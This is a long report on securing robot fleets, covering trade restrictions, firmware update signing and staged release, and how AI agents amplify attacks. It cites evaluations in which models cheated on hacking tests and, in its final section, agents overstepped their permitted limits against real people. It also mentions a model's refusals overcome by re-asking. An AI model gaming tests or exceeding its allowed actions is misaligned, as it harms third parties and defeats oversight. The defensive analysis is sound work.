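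Government purchases come under separate rules. The Pentagon keeps a list of companies that it says have ties to the Chinese military. The list includes DJI, and ABC News reported in July that Unitree had recently been added. The Defense Department may not contract with listed companies, and a broader ban covers buying their products through third parties (Chu, 2026, *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI's Pentagon listing*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times). In August an appeals court ordered a new review of DJI's case because the lower court had relied only on unclassified evidence. DJI stays on the list while a judge examines the classified evidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

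### Whether a different country of origin makes a fleet safer

Supporters of the restrictions can argue that patches don't remove a manufacturer's legitimate access to its machines. The government determination behind the robot listing warns that foreign-made robots collect data useful for spying and that malign actors could "remotely commandeer the robots". If Chinese companies supply most of the world's humanoids, the machines could be in every warehouse and very expensive to replace by the time there is proof of misuse. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defended the drone listing in *Protecting against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), citing its own reporting on the dangers posed by DJI and its Chinese competitor Autel.

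Critics object that the government has shown little public evidence. DroneDJ (2025) noted that no definitive audit had cleared or condemned DJI, and DroneXL (2025), which strongly opposes the drone restrictions, argued that the government acted without doing the security work. Some of the evidence may be classified, as in DJI's dispute with the Pentagon, in which case buyers cannot judge it. Beijing called the robot listing protectionist (ABC15, 2026). The requirement to move production gives that charge some support, although the FCC openly lists dependence on foreign suppliers among its reasons.

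Cost is another objection. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, opposes the rules and wants ones that target identifiable threats. CCIA (2026) estimates that the FCC's 2026 listings could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if proposed rules also take effect. The estimate covers all the 2026 listings, so robots account for only part of it.

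Another reply is that changing the country of origin does not fix poor engineering, and the record of US-branded products supports this. Systems from SharkNinja, Ghost Robotics and Aethon all lacked a basic login or ownership check, which moving a factory would not have fixed. But three cases cannot show that American makers are as careless as Chinese ones, because researchers do not pick their targets at random.

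The comparison might not favour American makers anyway. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues broke into the G1, but in the same paper they called its security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. Their ranking is questionable because they credit the G1 with having no hard-coded secrets while also reporting keys shared across the whole fleet.

A ban based on a robot's origin gives less protection than it seems to, because a foreign intelligence service with no power over an American maker can still exploit the maker's mistakes. Those mistakes, such as a bug in a Shark vacuum, do not reduce the risk that Beijing could demand use of Unitree's legitimate access to its robots. A restriction based on origin would do more against both risks if it came with security requirements for domestic robots, such as separate credentials for each machine and an ownership check on every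 command.

The restrictions may not reduce concentration either. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, so American buyers who avoid Chinese models will have few suppliers, and many could end up with the same one. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Associated Press that the ban protects US developers from price competition but will not materially slow China's humanoid industry. Robots from new American makers may also run ROS 2 and share its weak defaults. Buying from two makers helps only to the extent that they don't share code, components or a cloud platform.

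The October rule on components comes closer to tracing what machines share because it applies to devices from any country. The FCC has already used it to bar two products with chips from a Huawei subsidiary. However, the rule covers only hardware from companies named on the FCC's list, which includes foreign robots as a category but does not name Unitree. The rule does not cover shared software.

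The provision on updates may matter most for fleets already installed. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes the FCC as allowing authorised robots to receive software and firmware updates "at least until January 1, 2029". Unless the FCC extends that date, an American laboratory that buys an authorised Unitree robot today could lose its source of security fixes while the robot still has years of use left. Operators should note the date next to each affected model in their inventory and ask the maker how long it intends to supply fixes.

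## Inspecting the firmware update channel

An update is usually the only practical way to fix a firmware flaw in robots that customers already own. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran et al., 2021) calls a secure update mechanism a fundamental requirement for fixing flaws in connected devices, and adds that the mechanism can also change settings and add functions. This makes it the most powerful dependency that the robots in a fleet share. An intruder in a message broker can send only the commands that the firmware accepts, but someone who controls the updates can rewrite the firmware itself, including its speed limits and login checks, on every robot that installs the update.

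### The steps of a sound update

Suppose a maker has 10,000 delivery robots in service. Version 12 of their firmware has a flaw, and version 13 repairs it. A careful release goes like this:

1. The maker builds version 13 and signs it with a private key that it keeps off the internet. Without that key, an outsider cannot produce a file that the robots will accept.
2. The maker publishes a signed description of the update, called a manifest. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*, define one that records what the firmware is, where to find it, which devices it applies to and how cryptography protects it. The signature prevents anyone from relabelling genuine firmware for the wrong model.
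3. Each robot checks the manifest's signature, then the model, the version number and the expiry date. The version check keeps old flaws from returning. The expiry date stops an attacker from passing off last year's manifest as the newest one, which would keep the robot from ever learning of a repair.
4. The robot downloads the firmware and compares its size and hash with the manifest. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so this catches a swapped file. The size limit prevents an endless download from filling the robot's storage.
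5. The robot writes version 13 to a spare storage area while version 12 keeps running. If the power fails halfway, the robot still has a working version.
6. Once parked, the robot restarts with version 13 and tests itself. If the new version fails, the robot goes back to version 12, and the maker doesn't have to send a technician to every customer.

The spare area takes up memory. *Design of the Secure Smart Scooter with Automatic Lane Detection* (2026) describes both options for an electric scooter. Using one storage area leaves room for larger firmware, while using two makes installation safe. Firmware that starts normally but miscalculates the distance to a kerb will pass most self-tests, so it usually won't trigger the automatic return, and only people or monitoring in the field will catch it.

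### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a number that a computer calculates from a file to detect accidental damage. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing unnoticed. This is excellent protection against transmission errors, but it doesn't prevent tampering, because anyone who alters the file can calculate a new checksum to match. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a consumer exoskeleton whose firmware updates were unsigned and protected only by such a checksum.

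The maker signs the update file with a private key, and each robot carries the related public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. A valid signature therefore shows who approved the file, but not whether the file is any good.

Where the keys are stored matters as much as how the firmware is checked. The scooter in *Design of the Secure Smart Scooter with Automatic Lane Detection* checks firmware using a secret key in its secure storage. If every scooter held the same secret key and could use it to approve firmware, someone who extracted it from one scooter could approve firmware for all of them. This would repeat Yarbo's mistake with its shared password. A robot that holds only a public key avoids this risk because it stores no secret that can approve firmware.

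### Secure boot and old versions

Secure boot checks the firmware's signature at every start, so it can detect changes made after installation. According to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security chips in cars, start-up code that nobody can alter verifies the next program and runs it only if the check succeeds.

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reports that the main computer of Unitree's Go2 did not enforce secure boot. Someone with physical access to the robot could replace its system software, and the owner could not verify afterwards what was running. This matters most for rented, borrowed and second-hand robots. A working secure boot makes tampering much harder, although it does not fully resist physical attack, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out.

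Neither check stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw, such as version 12, because it also has a genuine signature. To prevent this, the robot stores the lowest version it may run, either in a protected counter or in chip fuses that nobody can reset.

This protection can conflict with the automatic return to the old version. The robot should raise its minimum to 13 only after version 13 has started successfully. Otherwise, a failed update leaves it with nothing it is allowed to run. Raising the minimum also prevents the owner from going back, even if the new version has removed a feature they relied on, so a considerate maker raises it only when an older version is dangerous.

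*Automotive HSMs* notes that vehicles last more than 10 to 15 years, so their makers must be able to revoke and replace keys over that time. Industrial robots can last as long, so their makers need this ability too.

### How The Update Framework and Uptane divide authority

If one key can approve every update, anyone who steals it can compromise the whole fleet. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification from 2009, divides the authority to sign among four roles. It grew out of research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular package managers, the programs that install software on Linux.

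| Role | What its signature confirms | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys count for each role | Robots trusting a stolen key indefinitely |
| Targets | Which files robots may install | Unapproved firmware |
| Snapshot | Which versions belong together | A mixture of files that the maker never released together |
| Timestamp | Which release is the newest | An old release passed off as the newest |

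The timestamp key has to be online because a server uses it automatically, perhaps every day. This makes it the easiest key to steal, but its theft does little harm. TUF forbids online keys for any role that ultimately decides which files a device may install.

Uptane adapts TUF to road vehicles, which, like robots, contain many small computers with their own firmware. Its standard lists connected devices and autonomous aircraft as other possible uses. Uptane requires two servers. The Image repository holds all approved firmware, and people sign its contents with offline keys. The Director repository automatically selects the firmware each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main computer installs firmware only if the Director's selection matches firmware in the Image repository.

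An intruder who controls only the Director therefore cannot introduce malicious firmware, but could still order a vehicle to install genuine firmware that is old or meant for another part. Uptane recommends that the Image repository also list a release counter and the compatible hardware, so that the vehicle can refuse such orders. Small computers, such as those that control a single motor, may be too weak to run all these checks. Uptane allows them to run a reduced check, but prohibits over-the-air updates to computers that check nothing.

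Uptane excludes some threats from its scope, including malware inside a trusted package and a break-in at the maker's build system. If an intruder plants code there before anyone signs the software, both servers will deliver it with valid signatures.

### When two of three keyholders must approve

TUF lets a maker require several signatures for one role. For example, the maker's heads of engineering, safety and security could each hold a key, and robots would install a release only if at least two of them had signed it.

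A thief who steals the engineering key can make only one valid signature, so the robots reject the file. Signing it twice with the same key counts as one signature. The other two keyholders can still release repairs, and the holders of the root keys can remove the stolen key from the list. Releases also continue if the head of engineering loses the key.

Let *p* be the chance that a thief obtains a given key within a year, and suppose that the thefts are independent. The chance that thieves obtain at least two keys is

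$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With *p* at 5%, *P* is about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the risk with a single key. If one key has already been stolen and nobody has noticed, the thief needs only one of the other two, and the chance of that within a year is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. That is nearly twice the 5% risk with a single key that is still safe. The maker therefore needs a way to detect a theft and a rehearsed way to revoke the stolen key.

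Real key thefts may not be independent, since one burglary can take all three keys from the same office safe. Uptane's deployment guide similarly says that using more online keys adds no security, because an intruder on the server can use them all. A thief with one key might also persuade a second keyholder to sign, so each keyholder should personally check the release before approving it.

The guide suggests requiring at least five of eight keys for the root role and gives three of four as an example for approving firmware. Commercial services also offer such thresholds. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, from the device-software company Foundries.io, describes a setup that requires two signatures for robots or other devices in customers' hands and one for test devices.

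According to The Update Framework, if thieves obtain enough root keys to meet the threshold, the maker should assume that the thieves have taken over the affected machines, and recovering safely is "nearly impossible". Uptane's guide recommends that car makers then update every vehicle by hand, for example at a dealership. Vacuum cleaner makers have no dealerships, so they would probably have to recall the machines.

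All three keyholders in the example work for the maker, so the threshold does not protect a customer from the maker. Uptane also allows a rule that several parties must sign the same firmware, and a large customer could in principle be one of them.

### Staged release and the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its software. It affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those that run Windows, as Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*. The file was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, so it affected an average of about 109,000 machines per minute. CrowdStrike had not been attacked and had approved the file itself, so a signature check would have let it through.

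CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file that made the software examine a 21st value when it had only 20. The software read beyond the end of its list and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's automated validator was also designed for 21 values, so it passed the file. Earlier tests had missed the error, and several earlier files had worked, because they accepted anything in the 21st position.

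CrowdStrike had not released this kind of file in stages. It now sends such files to a small group first, waits for results before each wider stage, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. Withdrawing the faulty file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had crashed. It took ten days for about 99% of the usual number to come back online.

CrowdStrike stresses that the file contained configuration data, not program code. A robot maker may likewise release firmware in stages but send maps, speed settings or new AI models to every robot at once, even though a bad map can stop a warehouse as completely as bad firmware can.

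How large the first stage should be depends on how rare a fault the maker wants to catch. If a fault affects a share *q* of the fleet, the chance that it appears on at least one of *n* randomly chosen robots is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If version 13 fails on one robot in 200, a first stage of 100 randomly chosen robots has a 39% chance of revealing the fault, and a first stage of 600 has a 95% chance. Such faults tend to affect robots with a particular motor or circuit board, so a maker can often catch them with far fewer robots by including every hardware version in the first stage.

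Releasing updates in stages also delays repairs. In their guide to safe releases, CISA and its partners (2024) warn that attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, which puts the robots still waiting for it at greater risk. They leave the pace to each maker, but suggest treating urgent security fixes differently from routine releases and recommend an emergency stop for any release that goes wrong. Stages of a few hours may be reasonable when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, while a routine change such as a new cleaning pattern can go out more slowly.

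### Remote support as a second channel

Many makers can also log in to a customer's robot to diagnose faults. If that login gives root access, a technician or anyone who steals their credentials may be able to install software without a signature, a version check or a staged release. Yarbo's hidden support channel survived factory resets and ordinary updates. Secure boot limits the damage because altered firmware will fail the check at the next start, but until then an intruder can drive the robot and watch its cameras. An operator should therefore inspect remote support as closely as the update channel.

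Customers can find out a lot by testing vehicles themselves, as Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, showed in 2025. It tested a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL in underground mines, where outside signals could not reach them, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2025).

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras on both buses had no internet connection. But Yutong could access the battery and power supply control system on its bus over a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, so in theory it could stop the bus. Experts also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, which the platform's provider has since fixed. A customer who examined only Yutong would have missed its dependence on that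 platform.

Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's statement that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnosis but not vehicle control. This may be true of steering and brakes, but Ruter's finding concerned the power supply, and cutting the power would stop a bus. Ruter tested what the connection made possible and did not catch Yutong misusing it.

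The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, so every repair required a physical connection to each bus. The comparison is weak evidence of how Dutch and Chinese engineering differ, because one bus was three years older than the other.

Ruter found that the Yutong bus had only one outside connection for its critical functions. According to Bus-News, removing the SIM card cuts that connection immediately. Ruter is also introducing a delay so it can inspect updates before they reach the bus.

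A robot operator can do much of this inspection with one robot and a few days. The operator first lists every connection, including any built-in mobile modem. Hookii's lawnmower has one, so cutting off its Wi-Fi would not isolate it. The operator then disconnects the robot to see what still works, and reconnects it through a firewall to log its traffic. Any unexplained connection, such as one at three in the morning, is worth investigating. Delaying updates is harder to get right, because a delay long enough for a proper inspection also holds back urgent fixes.

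### Questions for the maker

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) recommends protecting a computer's firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur, and recovering from them quickly and securely. NIST intends the guidelines for buyers as well as makers, and an operator can turn them into questions about a particular robot.

| Question | What a good answer contains |
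|---|---|
| Who can approve a release? | At least two people with separate offline keys, and a rehearsed plan for a stolen key |
| How do you protect the system that builds the firmware? | Restricted access, a record of every change, and a check of the finished file by someone other than its developer |
| Which computers in the robot check signatures? | A list that includes the motor controllers, with updates by cable only for any that cannot check |
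| Does the robot check its firmware at every start? | Secure boot switched on in the units sold, with model numbers |
| Can anyone reinstall an old version? | A minimum version in protected memory, and a rule for when it rises |
| What happens if an update fails? | A spare storage area, an automatic return to the old version, and an account of the last failed release |
| How do you release updates? | The size of each stage, the wait between stages and the conditions for stopping, with the same rules for settings, maps and AI models |
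| Can we choose when to install? | A schedule that the customer controls, with security fixes marked as urgent |
| Which other companies run part of the update service? | Their names, and the date and scope of the last independent test |
| Who can log in to our robots remotely? | Nobody by default; otherwise named staff, with the customer's approval, credentials that expire and a log the customer can read |
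| How long will you supply updates and replacement keys? | A date for each model |

Before placing a large order, a customer can ask for a demonstration on a spare robot. The maker's engineers try to install an altered firmware file and then a genuine but outdated one, and the robot should reject both. They then cut the power during a valid update, and the robot should restart with working firmware. A maker that has built these protections can demonstrate them in an afternoon. A maker that declines should at least provide an independent test report covering the same points.

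## Judging what AI agents add to the threat

Few people know how to look for flaws in robots, which has protected makers whose security is poor. AI agents could remove that protection, because they can do much of the work for anyone who pays for the computing time. The direct evidence on robots consists mainly of one small study and one accidental discovery, so judgments about the threat often have to rely on tests on ordinary computers.

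### What the three-robot study measured

In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published a paper on using their AI agent, CAI, to find security flaws in three consumer robots. CAI reported 9 flaws in the Hookii lawnmower, 12 in the Hypershell exoskeleton and 17 in a HOBOT window cleaner. IOActive, whose researcher co-wrote the paper, counts 16 of the 38 as critical and 14 as high severity. The team scored the flaws itself and did not apply for CVE numbers, because it thinks the CVE catalogue does little to get products fixed. Operators who rely on the catalogue may therefore never learn of these flaws.

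The team could reach 267 Hookii mowers through their shared credentials, but the paper describes no test in which a stranger's mower moved.

The agent needed about 7 hours in total, and would have needed about 3 with three copies working in parallel. The team estimates that experts would have needed 33 hours, nearly five times as long as the agent's total. Neither figure is a controlled measurement, since the agent's time is approximate and experts never did most of the work that the 33-hour estimate covers.

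In the paper's only real comparison, an independent team of people examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about 5 hours. At that rate, people would have needed 15 hours for all three robots, and the agent would have been about twice as fast instead of five times as fast. One robot is too few to settle the ratio, but the result suggests that the paper's estimate for experts may be too high. According to the abstract, such flaws once took even longer to find, "months of specialized security research". Yet by the paper's own estimate, experts would need less than one working week, or some weeks of combined labour if several specialists took part.

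Robot security specialists also guided the agent in the study, so it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same tool. Three of the 38 findings are weakly supported. Two came from reading the exoskeleton's app code, without a working attack, and one appeared only once, on the window cleaner's cloud platform. Alias Robotics, which employs the lead authors, sells robot security and so gains if readers are alarmed, but it has released CAI as open-source software, so sceptics can repeat the tests.

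All three robots lacked basic protections. A robot with the protections Boston Dynamics describes for Spot would have been a harder test, and the study doesn't show how CAI would have done against one.

### The DJI Romo discovery

A month before that study came out, Sammy Azdoufal reached about 7,000 DJI Romo vacuums with the help of the AI coding assistant Claude Code. DroneXL (2026) reports that his program collected over 100,000 messages in nine minutes. From Barcelona, he could pick out one vacuum by its serial number, see that it was cleaning with 80% of its battery left, and draw an accurate floor plan of the home. DJI's home battery stations also appeared because they used the same servers.

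DJI says it found the problem itself in late January. It released automatic patches on 8 and 10 February that required no action from owners, but the first did not reach all of DJI's servers. Shortly after a company spokesperson told The Verge that the flaw was fixed, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums, including the reporter's review unit, were still sending him data. On 17 February at least one other serious flaw was still open, and The Verge agreed not to describe it while DJI worked on a fix.

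The assistant contributed by studying the app. It did not have to get past any defence on the server, because DJI's broker had no ownership check, a failure that DroneXL calls basic.

Lichtenberg concludes from Azdoufal's case that AI coding tools make it much easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. But Lichtenberg's own article calls Azdoufal a software engineer, and according to TechSpot he was head of AI at a company that manages holiday properties. He was new to robot security, so the case is better evidence that an AI assistant can help a capable programmer work in an unfamiliar field.

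The Azdoufal case also suggests that more people will come across flaws nobody was looking for, because agents make idle projects worth trying. Azdoufal wanted to play with a vacuum cleaner, and he might have given up if the project had taken three weeks. He took his discovery to The Verge instead of exploiting it (Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*), but the next person may exploit what they find.

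### What the strongest models can do against ordinary computers

A maker's cloud, its phone app and the Linux computer inside a robot all use ordinary software, so general tests of AI hacking are relevant to fleets. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models, made by OpenAI, broke into it in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

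According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If *p* is the chance of success in one run, the chance of 12 successes in a row is

$$p^{12}$$

This drops below 5% once *p* is less than about 78%, so the model's true success rate on this network is very probably higher than that. The figure doesn't carry over to other networks. No security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

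This test involved no robots, but a robot maker's build system and update server usually sit on a company network. An intruder who reached them could tamper with the firmware of a whole fleet without studying a robot.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, uses real products in its test. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the test leaves the products' normal defences in place and does not tell the model where to look. The company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Irregular had to predict the difficulty in advance, which may explain why the hard challenges proved easier than the medium ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. GPT-6 Astra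 also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and an up-to-date mobile device.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two assessments used different tests, so both may be right about what they measured. The disagreement hardly matters for most of the robots in the public record, because a product with a shared password or no ownership check is far from hardened.

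Progress has also been fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could finish alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Over a year, that is growth by a factor of

$$2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9$$

Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months, which gives a factor of about 2.8 over a year. Models released since February have beaten both trends. However, AISI reported in July that models had cheated in all its hacking evaluations, so solving a task may not always demonstrate the skill it was meant to test.

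### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI and Anthropic can watch how people use their models and block attackers. They can't do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run on a private computer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as the strongest closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

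They can also be very cheap. An attempt of fixed length on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far on that network as the others did. It occasionally refused a task, but AISI only had to ask again a few times.

Later that month AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was about to become downloadable. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two tests. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards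 a working attack. The score for the leading US models comes from The Decoder.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 76.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24% |

The leading models gained full control of the target for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did so for none. However, Chrome is among the best-defended programs in everyday use, and a model that fails against it may still succeed against a robot that requires no password. Kimi K3 also completed the entire simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. These results are from July, so the best models people can download today are at least this capable.

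OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models remained 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. Cautious operators can use this range for planning, but it isn't a forecast, because AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

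The security company Forescout came closest to testing what a beginner could do. In early 2026, its researchers gave eight models, five of them open-weight, instructions of the kind an inexperienced attacker might write. All eight found the flaws in two short exercises. Four, including two of the open-weight models, built a working attack on a simple program. A year earlier, 93% of the models Forescout tested had failed to build attacks.

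The models did much worse on real software. Forescout chose a program that runs the login page on many Wi-Fi access points, removed some of its easier flaws and gave each model five attempts. In 5 of the 40 attempts, the model found a serious flaw that an attacker could use. Another 28 ended in false alarms, and in the remaining 7 the model missed the flaws that were there. In one of the five successful attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw that Forescout's own analysts had overlooked.

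A beginner would struggle to tell the 5 real findings from the 28 false ones, but an agent can do much of the sorting if it has a working copy of the target. In another Forescout experiment, an AI tool raised 72 alerts and discarded 66 itself. A second agent tried the remaining six on a running copy of the software and was left with two, both real and previously unknown. Anyone who owns a robot has a working copy to test on. All eight models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so Forescout's success rates probably understate what is possible now.

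### Whether the expertise barrier has gone

Attacking a robot used to require knowledge of its middleware, small embedded computers, radio links and mechanics, and few people knew all of these. IOActive wrote in April 2026 that "that barrier no longer exists". Alias Robotics also says that anyone with a good AI tool can now do the work. The two companies are relying on the same evidence, because IOActive's researcher helped write the three-robot study. Both companies also sell security services.

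Their strongest argument is the breadth of the agent's work. CAI moved between Bluetooth, phone apps, cloud servers and firmware, subjects that a company would normally divide among several specialists. It also pointed out likely breaches of European privacy law.

Past findings support sceptics who doubt that AI agents add much to the threat. In 2017, IOActive's researchers found nearly 50 flaws without any AI agent, and these were of the same kinds that CAI found nine years later. People also found the hospital robot flaws of 2022. If the flaws are this basic, AI may deserve little credit for finding them.

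This objection is right about the past, but less reassuring about the future. Easy flaws stayed hidden for years because hardly anyone looked for them, and looking takes little effort with agents. Even a mediocre agent can find basic flaws, so poor engineering makes the strong view more plausible.

The physical limits are a better objection. An agent in a data centre cannot bring an attacker within Bluetooth range of a Unitree G1, and someone has to buy a robot or get hold of its app. These limits disappear when the fault is in the maker's cloud, as it was at DJI, so agents probably add most to the risk for fleets that depend on a poorly checked server.

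Lack of motive also limits attacks. A criminal can make more money from a company's files than from its cleaning robots, and there is no publicly confirmed case of criminals using an AI agent against a robot fleet. But the people who hacked Ecovacs robots in 2024 had no apparent financial motive. If attacks require less skill, more people with petty or cruel reasons will be able to carry them out. Forescout has already seen experienced criminals teaching newcomers to use AI for fraud and for breaking into networks, though not for breaking into robots.

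IOActive's claim that the expertise barrier has gone is too strong for the evidence it cites, since specialists ran the three-robot study and a software engineer made the DJI discovery. The evidence does support a narrower claim, that a competent programmer no longer needs to know robotics, and the late-2026 tests suggest that the need for programming skill is weakening too. An industrial robot may stay in service for ten years, and its maker should not count on attackers lacking expertise for that long.

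### Which steps agents speed up

Agents speed up some parts of an attack and leave others as slow as before. If an agent makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher needs 30 hours to study a robot's software and 10 hours to buy it, open it and connect to its circuit board. An agent that makes the software study five times faster cuts the job from 40 hours to 16, so *S* is 2.5. Even an agent that finished the study instantly would leave 10 hours of hardware work, so that work becomes the main obstacle as agents improve.

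| Step | What an agent changes | What still limits an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and opening a robot | Little | Price, tools and practical skill |
| Studying an app or firmware | Hours of work instead of days | Encrypted firmware, false alarms |
| Covering many products | Several agents can work at once | Access to a robot of each model |
| Attacking a flaw after publication | A working attack may cost a few dollars | How much detail is public |
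| Getting within radio range | Nothing | Distance |
| Avoiding detection | Little so far | Whether anyone is watching |

AI agents are well suited to studying firmware because the work involves searching a lot of code for a few mistakes. A maker can encrypt the firmware, but that only delays an attacker who has the robot and can extract the code from it.

AI agents may increase scrutiny most for small makers' products. CAI spent an average of about 2 hours 20 minutes on each of the three robots. At that rate, even a product with a few hundred users becomes worth someone's time, and an agent can check it for the mistakes researchers have already reported in larger brands' robots.

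How quickly attacks follow a flaw's disclosure affects operators most directly. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which AI systems recreated working attacks on published flaws for an average of $2.77 each. A Unitree Go1, at $2,500, costs about 900 times as much, so the robot's price would deter more people than the attack's. Similarly, the leading models in ExploitBench used about half of the known flaws they received to take full control of the target.

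Robots are poorly prepared for this change because their owners are slow to update them and some makers take months to supply a fix. Forescout concludes that organisations can no longer assume they have months to fix a flaw, and it names industrial systems and connected devices among the least prepared. Operators should therefore check for new advisories every day and decide in advance who may take a robot offline.

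Evading detection is one area where models have made little progress. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts at tasks on evading defences, compared with 51% for its predecessor. This helps a fleet only if somebody is watching its servers. DJI's broker sent Azdoufal 100,000 messages, and no published account suggests that this triggered an alert.

### What defenders gain

A robot maker can run the same agents as an attacker, and it also has the source code, every version of the hardware and permission to test its own servers. If CAI could find 38 flaws in three unfamiliar products in an afternoon, the makers could have found many of them before the products went on sale.

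Most of the published evidence of such gains comes from outside robotics. In July 2026, AISI used leading models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. SC Media reports that Anthropic gave about 200 organisations early access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, before it released a version of the model with safeguards to the public. The programme has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years (Forescout). Robots that run the same software can benefit, but only after their makers pass on the fixes. Forescout also told the maintainers of the Wi-Fi software about the four new flaws it had found.

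Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues would go further and put defensive agents on the robots themselves. These agents would learn the robots' normal behaviour, detect attacks, and write and install repairs on their own. The paper does not test the idea. An agent would need root access to rewrite a robot's software, so a mistake by the agent, or an intruder who took it over, could do as much harm as a hijacked update channel.

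Once a flaw is found, the maker still has to write a repair, test it and deliver it to every robot, while an attacker can stop after finding one flaw that works. Some makers also turn away reports of flaws. When the researchers tried to report the exoskeleton's flaws, Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions".

Agents therefore probably help defenders most when a maker tests its own products and can fix a flaw on its servers, as DJI did within days. They help attackers most when a maker ignores reports or when each owner has to install the fix. More reports could make matters worse for a while, because the people who sort and check them are already behind. In 2024, before agents were this capable, NIST left 93.4% of new entries in its database unanalysed for months.

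### Agents that act outside their instructions

Besides carrying out attacks that people direct, AI agents can go beyond what anyone asked of them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July evaluation in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported incidents of their own. AISI's report doesn't mention robots, and AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

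The agents were trying to finish their assigned task. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible within the permitted limits, but in other runs agents broke those limits even though they had everything they needed. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off safeguards. It cannot yet say how likely this behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

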